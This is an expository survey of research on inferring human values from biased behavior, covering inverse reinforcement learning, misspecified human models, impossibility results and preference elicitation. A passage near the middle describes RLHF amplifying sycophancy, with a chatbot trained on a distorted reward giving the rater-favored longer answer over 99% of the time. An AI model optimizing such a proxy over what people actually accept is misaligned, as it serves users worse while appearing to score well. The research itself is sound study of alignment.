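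Comparing options can be hard even when a person perceives each number correctly. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses one formula for products, gambles and delayed payments. In this formula, the chance of choosing the better option depends on the difference in value divided by how dissimilar the options are. Suppose one apartment is $100 cheaper than an otherwise identical one. The difference and the dissimilarity are both $100, so the ratio is 1 and nearly everyone chooses correctly. Suppose instead that one apartment is $600 cheaper but the other has a shorter commute worth $500. The difference is still $100, but the dissimilarity is $1,100 ($600 plus $500), so the ratio is 0.09. The simplest version of the formula predicts that people choose the better apartment 55% of the time. A Boltzmann model with a fixed β would give the same probability for both pairs.

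Attention may link several biases too. In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018), people who looked more at losses than at gains appeared more loss averse, and people who paid less attention to probabilities had more strongly curved weighting functions. When the experimenters directed people's attention toward losses or gains, their estimated loss aversion (λ) changed, so attention seems to be a cause of loss aversion.

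The parsimony argument extends to beliefs. In *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (2023), Oeberst and Imhoff propose that many biases combine a basic belief with the habit of processing information to fit what one already believes. For example, someone who assumes they see the world correctly will conclude that a newspaper that disagrees with them is slanted. The proposal shortens the list of biases, but it has no equations, and most of the biases it covers concern how people judge themselves and others.

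### Planners with limited time and attention

Several of these models draw on resource-rational analysis, which treats biases as the result of making good use of limited time, memory and attention. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) applies a simple version to inferring goals. Its simulated person searches a limited number of steps ahead, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. In one puzzle, the person uses their only key on a door near the gem they want, and then can't open the next door. A learner that assumes good planning infers that the person wanted a different gem, but one that assumes limited planning can recognize the mistake.

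This model often needs less computation than the usual one, sometimes orders of magnitude less, because it has to plan only as far ahead as the person does. The usual model assumes near-optimal behavior, so it has to work out the best plan for every possible goal.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two other kinds of mistake, confused goals and slips in carrying out an action. In the gem puzzles, where the model left out confused goals, its inferences correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 human observers. The model did slightly worse than simpler ones when the only mistakes were slips, so unnecessary flexibility slightly hurt performance here too.

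Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The value of attending to a set of objects C is:

value of C = (how well the resulting plan works) − (number of objects in C)

A driver usually attends to sets of objects with a high value, but habits also add or subtract a bonus for particular kinds of object. For instance, someone from southern California may tend to ignore ice. The learner estimates these bonuses from the driver's routes.

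In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, the learner recovered the habits for ice and traffic cones well, but not the habit for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits were. The most harmful bias was therefore the hardest to measure, because it rarely affected behavior.

Banerjee and colleagues also gave the routes of a driver who tended to ignore ice to a learner built on the assumption that drivers pay full attention. The learner could adjust the driver's noise and patience, and could assign a positive reward to driving on ice. Even so, its best imitation was much noisier than the driver and mostly used one of two icy patches that the driver had used equally. None of the rewards available to the learner explained routes that resulted from failing to notice the ice.

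The method also worked in a realistic simulator, where about 12 minutes of driving were enough to estimate three habits. But the drivers in all these tests were simulated, and the learner was given their preferences. Reward inference would have to estimate preferences and habits together, which brings back the risk that an error in one compensates for an error in the other. The three habits were also on a list the researchers had written in advance.

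### Complexity without risk

Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) offers the most direct evidence that a single cause could explain much of prospect theory. Participants put a price on a set of 100 boxes, some of which contained money. Suppose 10 boxes contain $25 each and 90 are empty. In the lottery version, the participant gets the contents of one random box. In what Oprea calls the mirror version, they get a hundredth of the total money in the boxes, which is $2.50.

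The mirror involves no risk, so neither a taste for risk nor a distorted sense of probability should affect its price. Yet participants overpriced mirrors with few full boxes and underpriced those with many, much as they did with lotteries. Oprea concluded that the classic patterns in lottery pricing come largely from the difficulty of valuing a complicated option.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues disputed this in a 2025 comment. About 75% of participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and someone who confuses a mirror with a lottery will price the two alike. Among participants who made no mistakes, the prospect theory pattern appeared for lotteries but not for mirrors.

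Careless answers can also create the pattern. Suppose the possible prices run from $0 to $25 and 30% of participants answer at random, averaging $12.50. If everyone else gives the correct price, the average is $5.50 for a $2.50 mirror and $19.50 for a $22.50 mirror. Participants appear to overprice low-value mirrors and underprice high-value ones, although nobody has a bias in that direction.

The comment leaves only weak evidence that people have difficulty valuing gambles they understand. A defender of Oprea's view could reply that complexity causes misunderstanding, so leaving out confused people removes the effect under study. That may be true of some participants, but confusion about an unfamiliar experiment is different from difficulty in valuing a gamble.

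The dispute affects what a system should do after it sees someone pay $5 for a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $25. It should help the person avoid such purchases if they miscalculated, but buy them another ticket if they understood the odds and still wanted the first one.

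## How far does a wrong or missing bias distort what is inferred?

Predicting choices correctly is weak evidence that a learner has correctly inferred what a person wants. A learner can predict that someone will buy an overpriced lottery ticket without inferring whether they miscalculated or wanted the gamble. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could predict every day correctly, but if small errors in its model make it mispredict two days, it scores worse than the learner that is wrong about what the person wants.

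One objection is that the details of someone's behavior would reveal their goal, since someone cramming for an exam studies differently from someone who likes studying. Steinhardt and Evans find this objection reasonable but note that models closer to the real mechanism don't always predict better. For example, language models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than models based on grammar.

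In another simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. One inference model assumed she was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the conclusion that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she finished, its estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because the model now attributed all her choices to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

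### Small errors in the human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In one of their examples, a person chooses a setting from 0 to 1, as on a slider. The reward has one unknown parameter, which is near 0 if the person likes low settings and near 1 if they like high ones. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is almost right. But people who like low settings are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting within a trillionth of 1. They still do this less than once in a thousand tries, so the model's predictions are nearly perfect. If the learner sees only one choice, and it is one of these rare ones, it wrongly infers that the person likes high settings.

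Hong and colleagues can construct such a quirk for any human model and any set of observed actions, as long as actions vary continuously. They consider such a quirk unlikely in practice because it would have to fall exactly where the data are. In the slider example, a few dozen more settings would show what the person likes.

Their second theorem limits the damage on average. It measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. If the model predicts 50% and the truth is 57%, the divergence is about 0.01. Averaged over the data sets the person might produce:

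squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The constant c reflects how strongly choices depend on the reward. For a choice between two options at β = 1, c is the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If p always stays near one half, c is about 0.25, and a divergence of 0.01 can shift the inferred difference in reward by at most about 0.28. If p can reach 0.99, c is about 0.01, and the same divergence can shift the inferred difference by up to 1.4.

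The theorem requires "strong log-concavity" of both the person's behavior and the learner's model. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. Simple loss aversion usually meets this condition, since raising the prize in a bet makes a loss-averse person steadily more willing to take it. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter may violate it. Such a person takes the short road to the cafe, past the donut store, if donuts are mediocre, takes the long road to avoid the store if donuts are tempting, and takes the short road again to buy one if donuts are better still.

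Hong and colleagues found that even near-optimal behavior on a grid of nine squares can violate the condition. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

The bound can also be too loose to use. For a myopic person, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence with a formula that depends on the number of actions, the largest reward and the two discount factors. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.90, the limit is:

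2 × 5 × 3 × 0.08 / (0.02 × 0.10) = 1,200

That limit is too high to rule anything out, so the experiments are better evidence of how much error to expect. In the first set, simulated people crossed small grids with lava squares, where 30% of moves went astray. They could go to a distant goal or to a nearer, less valuable stop. Some underestimated the chance of going astray, and others were myopic. The learner assumed neither bias and inferred how much the goal was worth. Its error rose with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally.

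The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad from the way someone flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning to fly. Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad off to one side. They trained a neural network to imitate these people. The learner modeled the human as a mixture of this network and a near-optimal pilot, and its estimates of the pad's location improved steadily as the network's share grew.

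That is encouraging, but the test was easy because the learner had only one number to infer and every improved model contained more of the right answer. A designer who adds a loss aversion equation to a human model can't be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter test. They gave the learner unlimited data and asked how a person could depart from the assumed human model without causing a mistake that matters. At a minimum, the learned reward should have the same best policies (rules for what to do in every situation) as the true reward. Ideally, it should also rank all other policies correctly.

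| Assumed human model | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best action in each situation is still the most likely and no action is impossible | A different β |
| Maximum causal entropy (the person values reward plus some randomness in their actions) | No simple description | A different weight on randomness |

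A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can therefore still infer the best action when a bias makes good actions less likely, as long as the bias never makes a worse action the most likely choice. A person with λ = 1.31 accepts a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10 about 72% of the time, so the learner correctly infers that accepting is better. But the condition has to hold in every situation, and it fails when the flip wins $12 or loses $10. The same person refuses that flip about 63% of the time, so the learner wrongly infers that refusing is better. The learner gets the whole ranking right only if β is also the same in every situation, which it isn't for a rater who gets careless late in the day.

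None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even values close to the truth don't guarantee a reward close to the truth. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that such values would give one. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the same ranking of policies) to 1 (the opposite ranking), and most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward, so in the worst case its reward may be no better than one picked at random.

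Even a small error in the discount factor a learner assumes can distort what it infers about a person's rewards. Suppose a person can go straight home or stop at a cafe on the way, and their discount factor is 0.90 per step. A second version of this person gets 900 more points for reaching the cafe and 1,000 fewer for the next step, from the cafe to home. The changes cancel out, because 1,000 points one step later count as 900 now. Both versions therefore behave the same way, and the learner infers the same thing from each. But if the learner uses a discount factor of 0.91, the two changes are worth 900 − 910 = −10, which may be enough to make the stop a bad idea. The learner therefore can't be right about both versions. With larger numbers, an even smaller error in the discount factor would cause the same problem.

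A mistake about how actions work has a similar effect. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right goes straight a third of the time and diagonally otherwise. One person gets 1 point for any move to the right. Another loses 1 point for moving straight right but gets 2 for moving diagonally right. On this floor both average 1 point per attempt, so they behave alike. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first wants to go right and the second doesn't. A learner that wrongly thinks the floor is dry can't tell which person it is watching.

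Small errors in the observed behavior can also distort what is inferred. In a Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person chooses A 50.25% of the time if they value it 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% of the time if they value it 0.01 less. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal hardly matters here because the person barely prefers either option, but Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains when the learner considers only rewards of a fixed overall size. They also show that it affects every human model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward. This includes a Boltzmann model with loss aversion added, so adding more biases to the model doesn't remove the problem.

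### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data best and for measuring error by the distance between parameters. Two rewards can have nearly equal parameters and still rank policies in opposite ways, as in the example with 0.01. They also point out that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds.

Those criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when the reward has a few well-behaved parameters. Skalse and Abate look for the worst error among all possible rewards, including ones few people would have, such as gaining 900 points on arriving at a cafe and losing 1,000 on leaving it. A prior that favors simple rewards makes such rewards unlikely.

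*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) examines how much such restrictions help. If the only rewards come at the end of a two-step task, a wrong discount factor has the same effect as a wrong β, which is harmless here. But in general, a restriction helps only if it makes the error irrelevant to behavior or turns it into one to which the human model is already robust. The restricted set must also contain the true reward. This is easy to ensure when the only unknown is the location of a landing pad, but much harder in value learning, where nobody knows in advance what form the reward takes.

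Skalse's theorems about specific human models don't cover hyperbolic discounting or prospect theory, so they don't quantify the harm from using λ = 2.25 when the true value is 1.3.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports a view between these two positions. It considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. The learned reward does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator's own behavior would suggest, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. The effect of a small mistake therefore stays fairly small, but no number of demonstrations removes it. The result applies only if some reward close to the true one explains the person's behavior. It would not cover the driver who keeps crossing ice because they fail to notice it, if no such reward explains the route.

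### How a bias can help the learner

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that irrational people can be easier to learn from than rational ones if the learner models them correctly. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver reveals their preference, because they start to pass on the right if they like speed and stay in the lane if they don't.

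Random mistakes can be informative too. Someone who always picks the better option behaves the same whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so an observer can infer how strongly they prefer it from how often they make mistakes.

Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. They scored the learner by its log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. Every bias except the one based on prospect theory had at least one strength at which the simulated person revealed more about the reward than a rational person did. This doesn't mean that biased people usually reveal more, because the comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, many other strengths made inference harder, and the learner knew the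 exact equation for each bias.

When the learner instead treated a biased person as rational apart from noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behavior. For example, when a person with λ = 2 refuses a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10, a learner that assumes λ = 1 assigns a probability of only 0.08 to the truth, that the person has nothing against gambling. Its log loss is about 2.6, compared with 0.69 if it had ignored the refusal and kept its prior of 0.5.

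Chan and colleagues also found that a learner with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed only noise. This helps modelers, who can rarely measure a person's λ precisely. But the people were simulated, so the modeler could always choose the right kind of bias.

### When adjusting β is enough

The easiest response to an unknown bias is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate β from data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In a calibration phase, they told people what to aim for, so that the reward was known, and chose the β that best explained the feedback. They then used this β to infer unknown rewards. This worked better than fixing β at 1, even when people had systematic biases such as myopia. The result held for both simulated and real people.

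Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong β is harmless with unlimited data. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves behavior unchanged, so a wrong β only changes the scale of the inferred reward. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had just five pieces of feedback and a fixed set of possible rewards. It couldn't rescale the rewards to make up for a wrong β, so the error could distort what it inferred. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low.

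For example, suppose A is better than B by 2 points, and the learner starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be the better option by that amount. The person has β = 0.5 and so picks A 73% of the time. In five choices, they will pick A twice and B three times about one time in ten. After seeing those choices, a learner with the correct β gives a probability of 0.27 to A being better. With β = 0.1 it gives 0.45, which is close to its prior of 0.5. With β = 3 it gives 0.002, because it treats every choice as almost certainly correct.

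A lower β works well when a bias pushes in different directions on different occasions. Suppose coming first adds 1 to the log odds that an answer is chosen, and the developer randomizes the order. An answer that is better by 1 point then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 69% overall. A Boltzmann model with β of about 0.8 predicts the same 69%, so the learner infers the correct direction and size of the preference without modeling the order effect.

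Fitting β to calibration data fails to correct for a bias that always favors the same option. Suppose an answer's log odds of being chosen rise by 1 for each point by which it is better (β = 1), and by another 1 if it is the longer answer. In calibration, the better answer is always ahead by 2 points and is the longer one half of the time. Raters choose it 95% of the time when it is longer and 73% when it is shorter, an average of 84%, so the fitted β is 0.84. If a short answer is then better than a long one by 0.5 points, raters choose it only 38% of the time, and the learner wrongly infers that the long answer is better.

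| Human model | Inferred advantage of the short answer |
|---|---|
| β = 1, no length bias | −0.5 |
| β = 0.84, no length bias | −0.6 |
| β = 1, length adds 1 to the log odds | +0.5 |

Fitting β makes the estimate slightly worse here, and a much lower β would only delay the mistake. Suppose the learner considers two possibilities, that the short answer is better by 0.5 or worse by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the odds against the truth are about 3 to 1 after 100 comparisons, but about 160,000 to 1 after 1,000. Lowering β only for comparisons likely to trigger the bias, as Horter and colleagues do, would limit the error if other comparisons can supply the missing information.

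The calibration data already contained enough information to work out the length bonus. The success rates of 95% and 73% correspond to log odds of 3 and 1, and the bonus is half the difference between them. Fitting a single β averaged that difference away. A developer who examined long and short answers separately would have found it, but would have had to suspect that length mattered before looking.

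Sometimes no value of β helps because no set of scores fits the choices. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, A to D.

Raters prefer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time and C to B 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce, so the best-fitting scores get at least one of the comparisons wrong. Raters favor A and B over C and D in log odds averaged over pairs, but the fitted reward is higher on average for C and D.

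Training a chatbot on a distorted reward makes the distortion larger. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a mixture of what people really accept and a feature that raters happened to reward. In one of its examples, the reward looks accurate in training, but optimizing it lowers the share of answers that people accept. RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / penalty), where the penalty discourages the chatbot from drifting from its original behavior. The raters chose the worse, longer answer 62% of the time. Suppose the chatbot initially gives the short and long answers equally often, and the penalty is 0.1. With the fitted β of 0.84, the trained chatbot gives the longer answer more than 99% of the time.

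## Can a hand-written list ever be long enough for learning human values?

A developer who discovers that raters favor long answers can add a term for length to the human model. Several alignment researchers doubt that additions of this kind could ever be enough for value learning. Their case rests on four premises:

1. People make systematic errors of so many kinds that any hand-written list will leave some out.
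2. If an error is missing from the list, the learner treats it as something the person wants.
3. Behavior alone doesn't reveal the omission.
4. A capable system that acts on the inferred wants will meet situations where the difference matters.

Rohin Shah argues in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) that humans are too complicated for any codified model of their mistakes to be right. Skalse and Abate say much the same about the human models now in use. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that besides having hundreds of named biases, people forget things, plan only a little way ahead and hold false beliefs.

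Steinhardt and Evans give an everyday example that supports the second premise. Someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the learner infers that they like resetting them. Neither hyperbolic discounting nor loss aversion would explain the resets, and a modeler who thought of adding forgetfulness would still need to specify which strings of characters people forget.

The third premise rests on a theorem by Mindermann and Armstrong. The fourth comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Christiano accepts that a simple model of error can be good enough for driving from one place to another, but doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. Shah adds a commercial reason to expect the harder cases. If safe systems can't outperform people, developers will probably use unsafe ones that can.

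### A complete record of what someone would do

In what Christiano calls the "easy goal inference problem", a learner has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible sequence of experiences, and must work out roughly what the person wants. This is easy only compared with the real problem, where data are scarce. Christiano considers the easy version wide open even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

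The table shows what the person will do in every case. Suppose they treat coin flips as someone with λ = 2 would. Perhaps losing $10 really is twice as bad for them as winning $10 is good. In that case, a coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10 is worth −$2.50 to them, and an assistant should refuse it on their behalf. Or perhaps they exaggerate how bad a loss will be, in which case the flip is worth +$2.50 and the assistant should accept. Both accounts predict every entry in the table, so a better model of behavior can't help the learner choose between them.

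A system that uses a perfectly accurate model of a person to decide what to do will copy the person, mistakes included. Making the model's predictions more accurate, as engineers normally would, is therefore not enough to make the system do better than the person. The system also has to know which parts of the person's behavior are mistakes, and only the model of error specifies that. For this reason, Christiano calls the error model "the main affair".

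It's also unclear where a neutral standard for errors would come from. Christiano suggests that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimizes is something like reproductive success, which no one wants an assistant to pursue. More progress in cognitive science might even show that the question has no well-defined answer.

Economists have had a similar argument. Many behavioral economists respond to inconsistent choices by trying to recover the preferences a person would have had without the errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* for presupposing that each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences economists can uncover.

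### Why every reward fits

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong gives an example from poker. Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob, want to lose to him and expect to lose. Watching Alice in other situations would probably show which explanation is right, because people usually know what a reasonable explanation looks like. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is about a learner that lacks this knowledge.

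Let π be the person's policy. A planner p and a reward function R explain the person's behavior if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes two steps:

1. Choose any reward function R at all.
2. Define a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives, so that p(R′) = π for every R′. Then p(R) = π.

The proof works for any reward function R, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does. More data can't rule any of them out, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows the person's whole policy.

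The planner in this proof is absurd, but others do the same damage. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If a person always chooses a cafe over a donut store, a learner without further assumptions can't rule out any of these explanations:

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| The cafe | They take what they want most |
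| Donuts | They take what they want least |
| Nothing | They go to the cafe regardless |

An assistant that accepted the second explanation would bring them donuts. Choosing a compromise would not protect the assistant from a large loss either. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, if the only options are the cafe and donuts, an assistant that tosses a coin loses half of what is at stake on average.

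### Why simpler explanations don't rescue inference

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong considered the same approach, measuring an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner p and a reward R explain a person's behavior, applying p to R generates that behavior, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself. A planner that ignores the reward and just outputs the behavior adds only a line or two of code, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. So is the explanation that the person gets a point for every action they in fact take, which treats every bias as a preference.

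Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that any sensible explanation is much more complex than these. It would have to specify, for instance, why anchors seem to affect what people offer to pay for chocolate more than what they offer for wine. Armstrong argues more simply in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their behavior, so the extra information must come from elsewhere.

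This second step is a conjecture with a weakness. Human behavior is very complex, so a sensible explanation can be very complex too and still be the shortest way to generate it. Similar reasoning would also seem to rule out learning the laws of physics. The theory "The universe started empty, and the only law is that all of these events happen" fits every observation and is about as short as a full list of the events, but physicists don't take it seriously.

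The sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would need only a few extra symbols. Simplicity priors typically halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code, so if the two minus signs take three bits, the prior makes the sensible version eight times as likely. But in a programming language that describes penalties instead of rewards, the flipped version could be shorter. The prior would then favor the flipped version, and no observation could correct this, since both versions predict the same behavior.

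### Assuming that people are fairly competent

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behavior. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational. Mindermann and Armstrong hope a few such assumptions would be enough for a learner.

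An obvious candidate assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Shah suspects that people have a built-in prior like this for interpreting each other. The assumption rules out the planner that always chooses what it wants least. A commenter proposed it to Armstrong under the post *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, together with the assumption that human values are simple. Armstrong replied that the learner would still infer the wrong values unless "fairly good" included a proper account of human biases, such as the difference between an anchoring effect and a preference. The modeler would have to write that account by hand, which is the hard part of the problem. The commenter answered that the inferred values, though wrong, would at least be correlated with the right ones.

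Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, worked out what a modest assumption of competence can achieve. They consider a person who is still discovering what they like, such as someone trying out film genres. The person's regret after T choices is what they lost by not choosing the best option a* every time:

regret = T·R(a*) − (R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T))

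The only assumption is that the person's regret per choice shrinks toward zero. They can learn in any way and make any mistakes, as long as they eventually stop making serious ones.

The learner can then find the best option with a simple method, which is to always guess that the person's latest choice is the best one. Its total loss is at most one point more than the limit on the person's own regret. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the whole reward function. Suppose someone settles on thrillers, which they value at 1. They might value comedies at 0.9 and documentaries at 0.2, or the other way around. Either way, they end up watching thrillers every night, so an assistant that has run out of thrillers can't work out which of the other two to suggest.

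If the person's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the occasional comedy shows how much they like comedies. A learner that knows β can then estimate the whole reward function, apart from a constant. This requires assuming much more about how people make mistakes.

Even the modest assumption that people's average regret falls over repeated choices rules out the persistent biases that bias lists are meant to cover, though it does rule out absurd explanations of their behavior too. Suppose a person cares only about money but exaggerates losses, and so refuses every coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10. Each refusal gives up $2.50 on average, so after 100 refusals their total regret is $250 and their average regret per choice is still $2.50. A learner that assumed this average would fall would wrongly infer that refusing is best for them.

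### Two users who make the same choices

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that persistent bias can be invisible even without absurd planners. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with fixed but unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

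A biased user misperceives some results. They register a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the rate they experience is:

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

With u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, two options with true rates of 0.5 and 0.7 look better than they are:

| True success rate | Rate the biased user experiences |
|---|---|
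| 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 |

This person behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really do succeed 60% and 72% of the time, provided both start with the same beliefs. Their first choices then have the same probabilities. After choosing the same option, both register a success with the same probability, so their beliefs and the probabilities of their next choices change in the same way. The same reasoning applies to every later choice, so the observer's estimate of which user it is watching never changes. In simulations, standard classifiers told such users apart with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing.

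The learner here has the correct equation for the bias and the exact values of u and v. Even so, adding the right entry to the list is not always enough, because the learner must also determine whether the entry applies.

The harm from this confusion depends on the decision. In this example the better option still looks better, but the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.12. Suppose an assistant could ensure that the user always got the second option, but doing so lost the user the equivalent of 0.15 successes each time. This would be worthwhile for the biased user, who actually gains 0.20, but not for the unbiased user, who gains only 0.12. The bias can also reverse the order. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, one of the combinations that Biechy and colleagues simulated, rates of 0.5 and 0.7 become 0.55 and 0.45, so the user prefers the worse option.

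The result depends on the observer not seeing the actual outcomes. In the simulations, an observer who could see them learned to tell the two users apart. A shopping site can often see some outcomes, such as whether a product broke, but it can't see others, such as whether the buyer enjoyed it.

### Revealing a bias by causing failures

Biechy and colleagues also have a positive result, for confirmation bias. In their version, the more a user believes in an option, the less likely they are to notice when it fails:

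chance of noticing a failure ≤ C × (1 − expected success rate)^p, with p above 1

With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects an option to work 90% of the time notices at most 1% of its failures, so they can get stuck on a bad option forever.

The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable if the observer can interfere. Suppose a user's experience with an option amounts to five successes and one failure, so they expect it to work about 83% of the time. The observer then makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user now expects a success rate of 23% (5 out of 22) and usually switches to another option. A user who registered those 16 failures as successes expects 95% (21 out of 22) and stays.

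In simulations, 16 forced rounds made the two types of user different enough for an observer to classify about 95% of them correctly. A gentler method, in which the observer causes a failure only when the user chooses the option on their own, took 27 rounds but reduced the average number of failures for unbiased users from 16.1 to 9.6.

The simulated bias was extreme, however. With the settings behind these figures, the biased user would notice about one failure in 3,600. Milder biases were also detectable up to a point, but the two users behave more alike as the bias weakens. The method can also fail for the simpler bias with fixed u and v. If v = 0, both users register every forced failure as a failure, so the test can't distinguish them. With v = 0.3, the biased user would see a forced failure as a success 30% of the time, which should help the observer, but Biechy and colleagues don't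 establish by how much. They also don't know whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias.

They don't recommend the test for real use, because sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away and they think fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. The test can also check only for biases that a researcher has already listed, which matters more for the argument about lists. The observer compared an unbiased user with a user who had one specified bias, so a person who stayed with a failing option out of loyalty or habit would also look biased.

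### Narrow tasks

One reply to the negative argument is that most systems don't need to learn human values in general. A system that recommends routes needs to model a driver's habits and patience, but not the endowment effect. A short, rough list may be enough, because Chan and colleagues found that modeling the right kind of bias helps even when its strength is wrong. Christiano agrees that this approach works in sufficiently narrow domains.

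Even a narrow task can depend on judgments about what people really want. Armstrong's example is a program that detects clickbait, roughly content that people click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see. The programmers choose the first examples, label the doubtful ones, and keep adjusting the program until its results look right, relying at each stage on their own sense of what counts as a mistake. This usually works because programmers and users have similar intuitions, but Armstrong expects it to fail for unfamiliar kinds of content and for users who differ from the programmers.

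### Asking people about their mistakes

People can also say what they want. Leike and colleagues note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that asking a robot for coffee at 8 every morning is much easier than making it at 8 for several days while the robot watches. Someone who misses a deadline can likewise explain that they underestimated the work.

In principle, this doesn't escape the theorem. Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say in answer to any question, and a planner can produce false statements as easily as bad choices, so the learner needs a rule for when to believe people. But "believe what someone says about their own mistakes after they have had time to think" is a single assumption that covers even errors no psychologist has named. That is a large improvement for a designer over writing an equation for each bias.

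The rule still has gaps. Mindermann and Armstrong cite Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other studies found that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and that the order of questions can change people's judgments of their own values. People also can't report influences they don't notice, as with the students whose Social Security numbers affected what they would pay for a keyboard.

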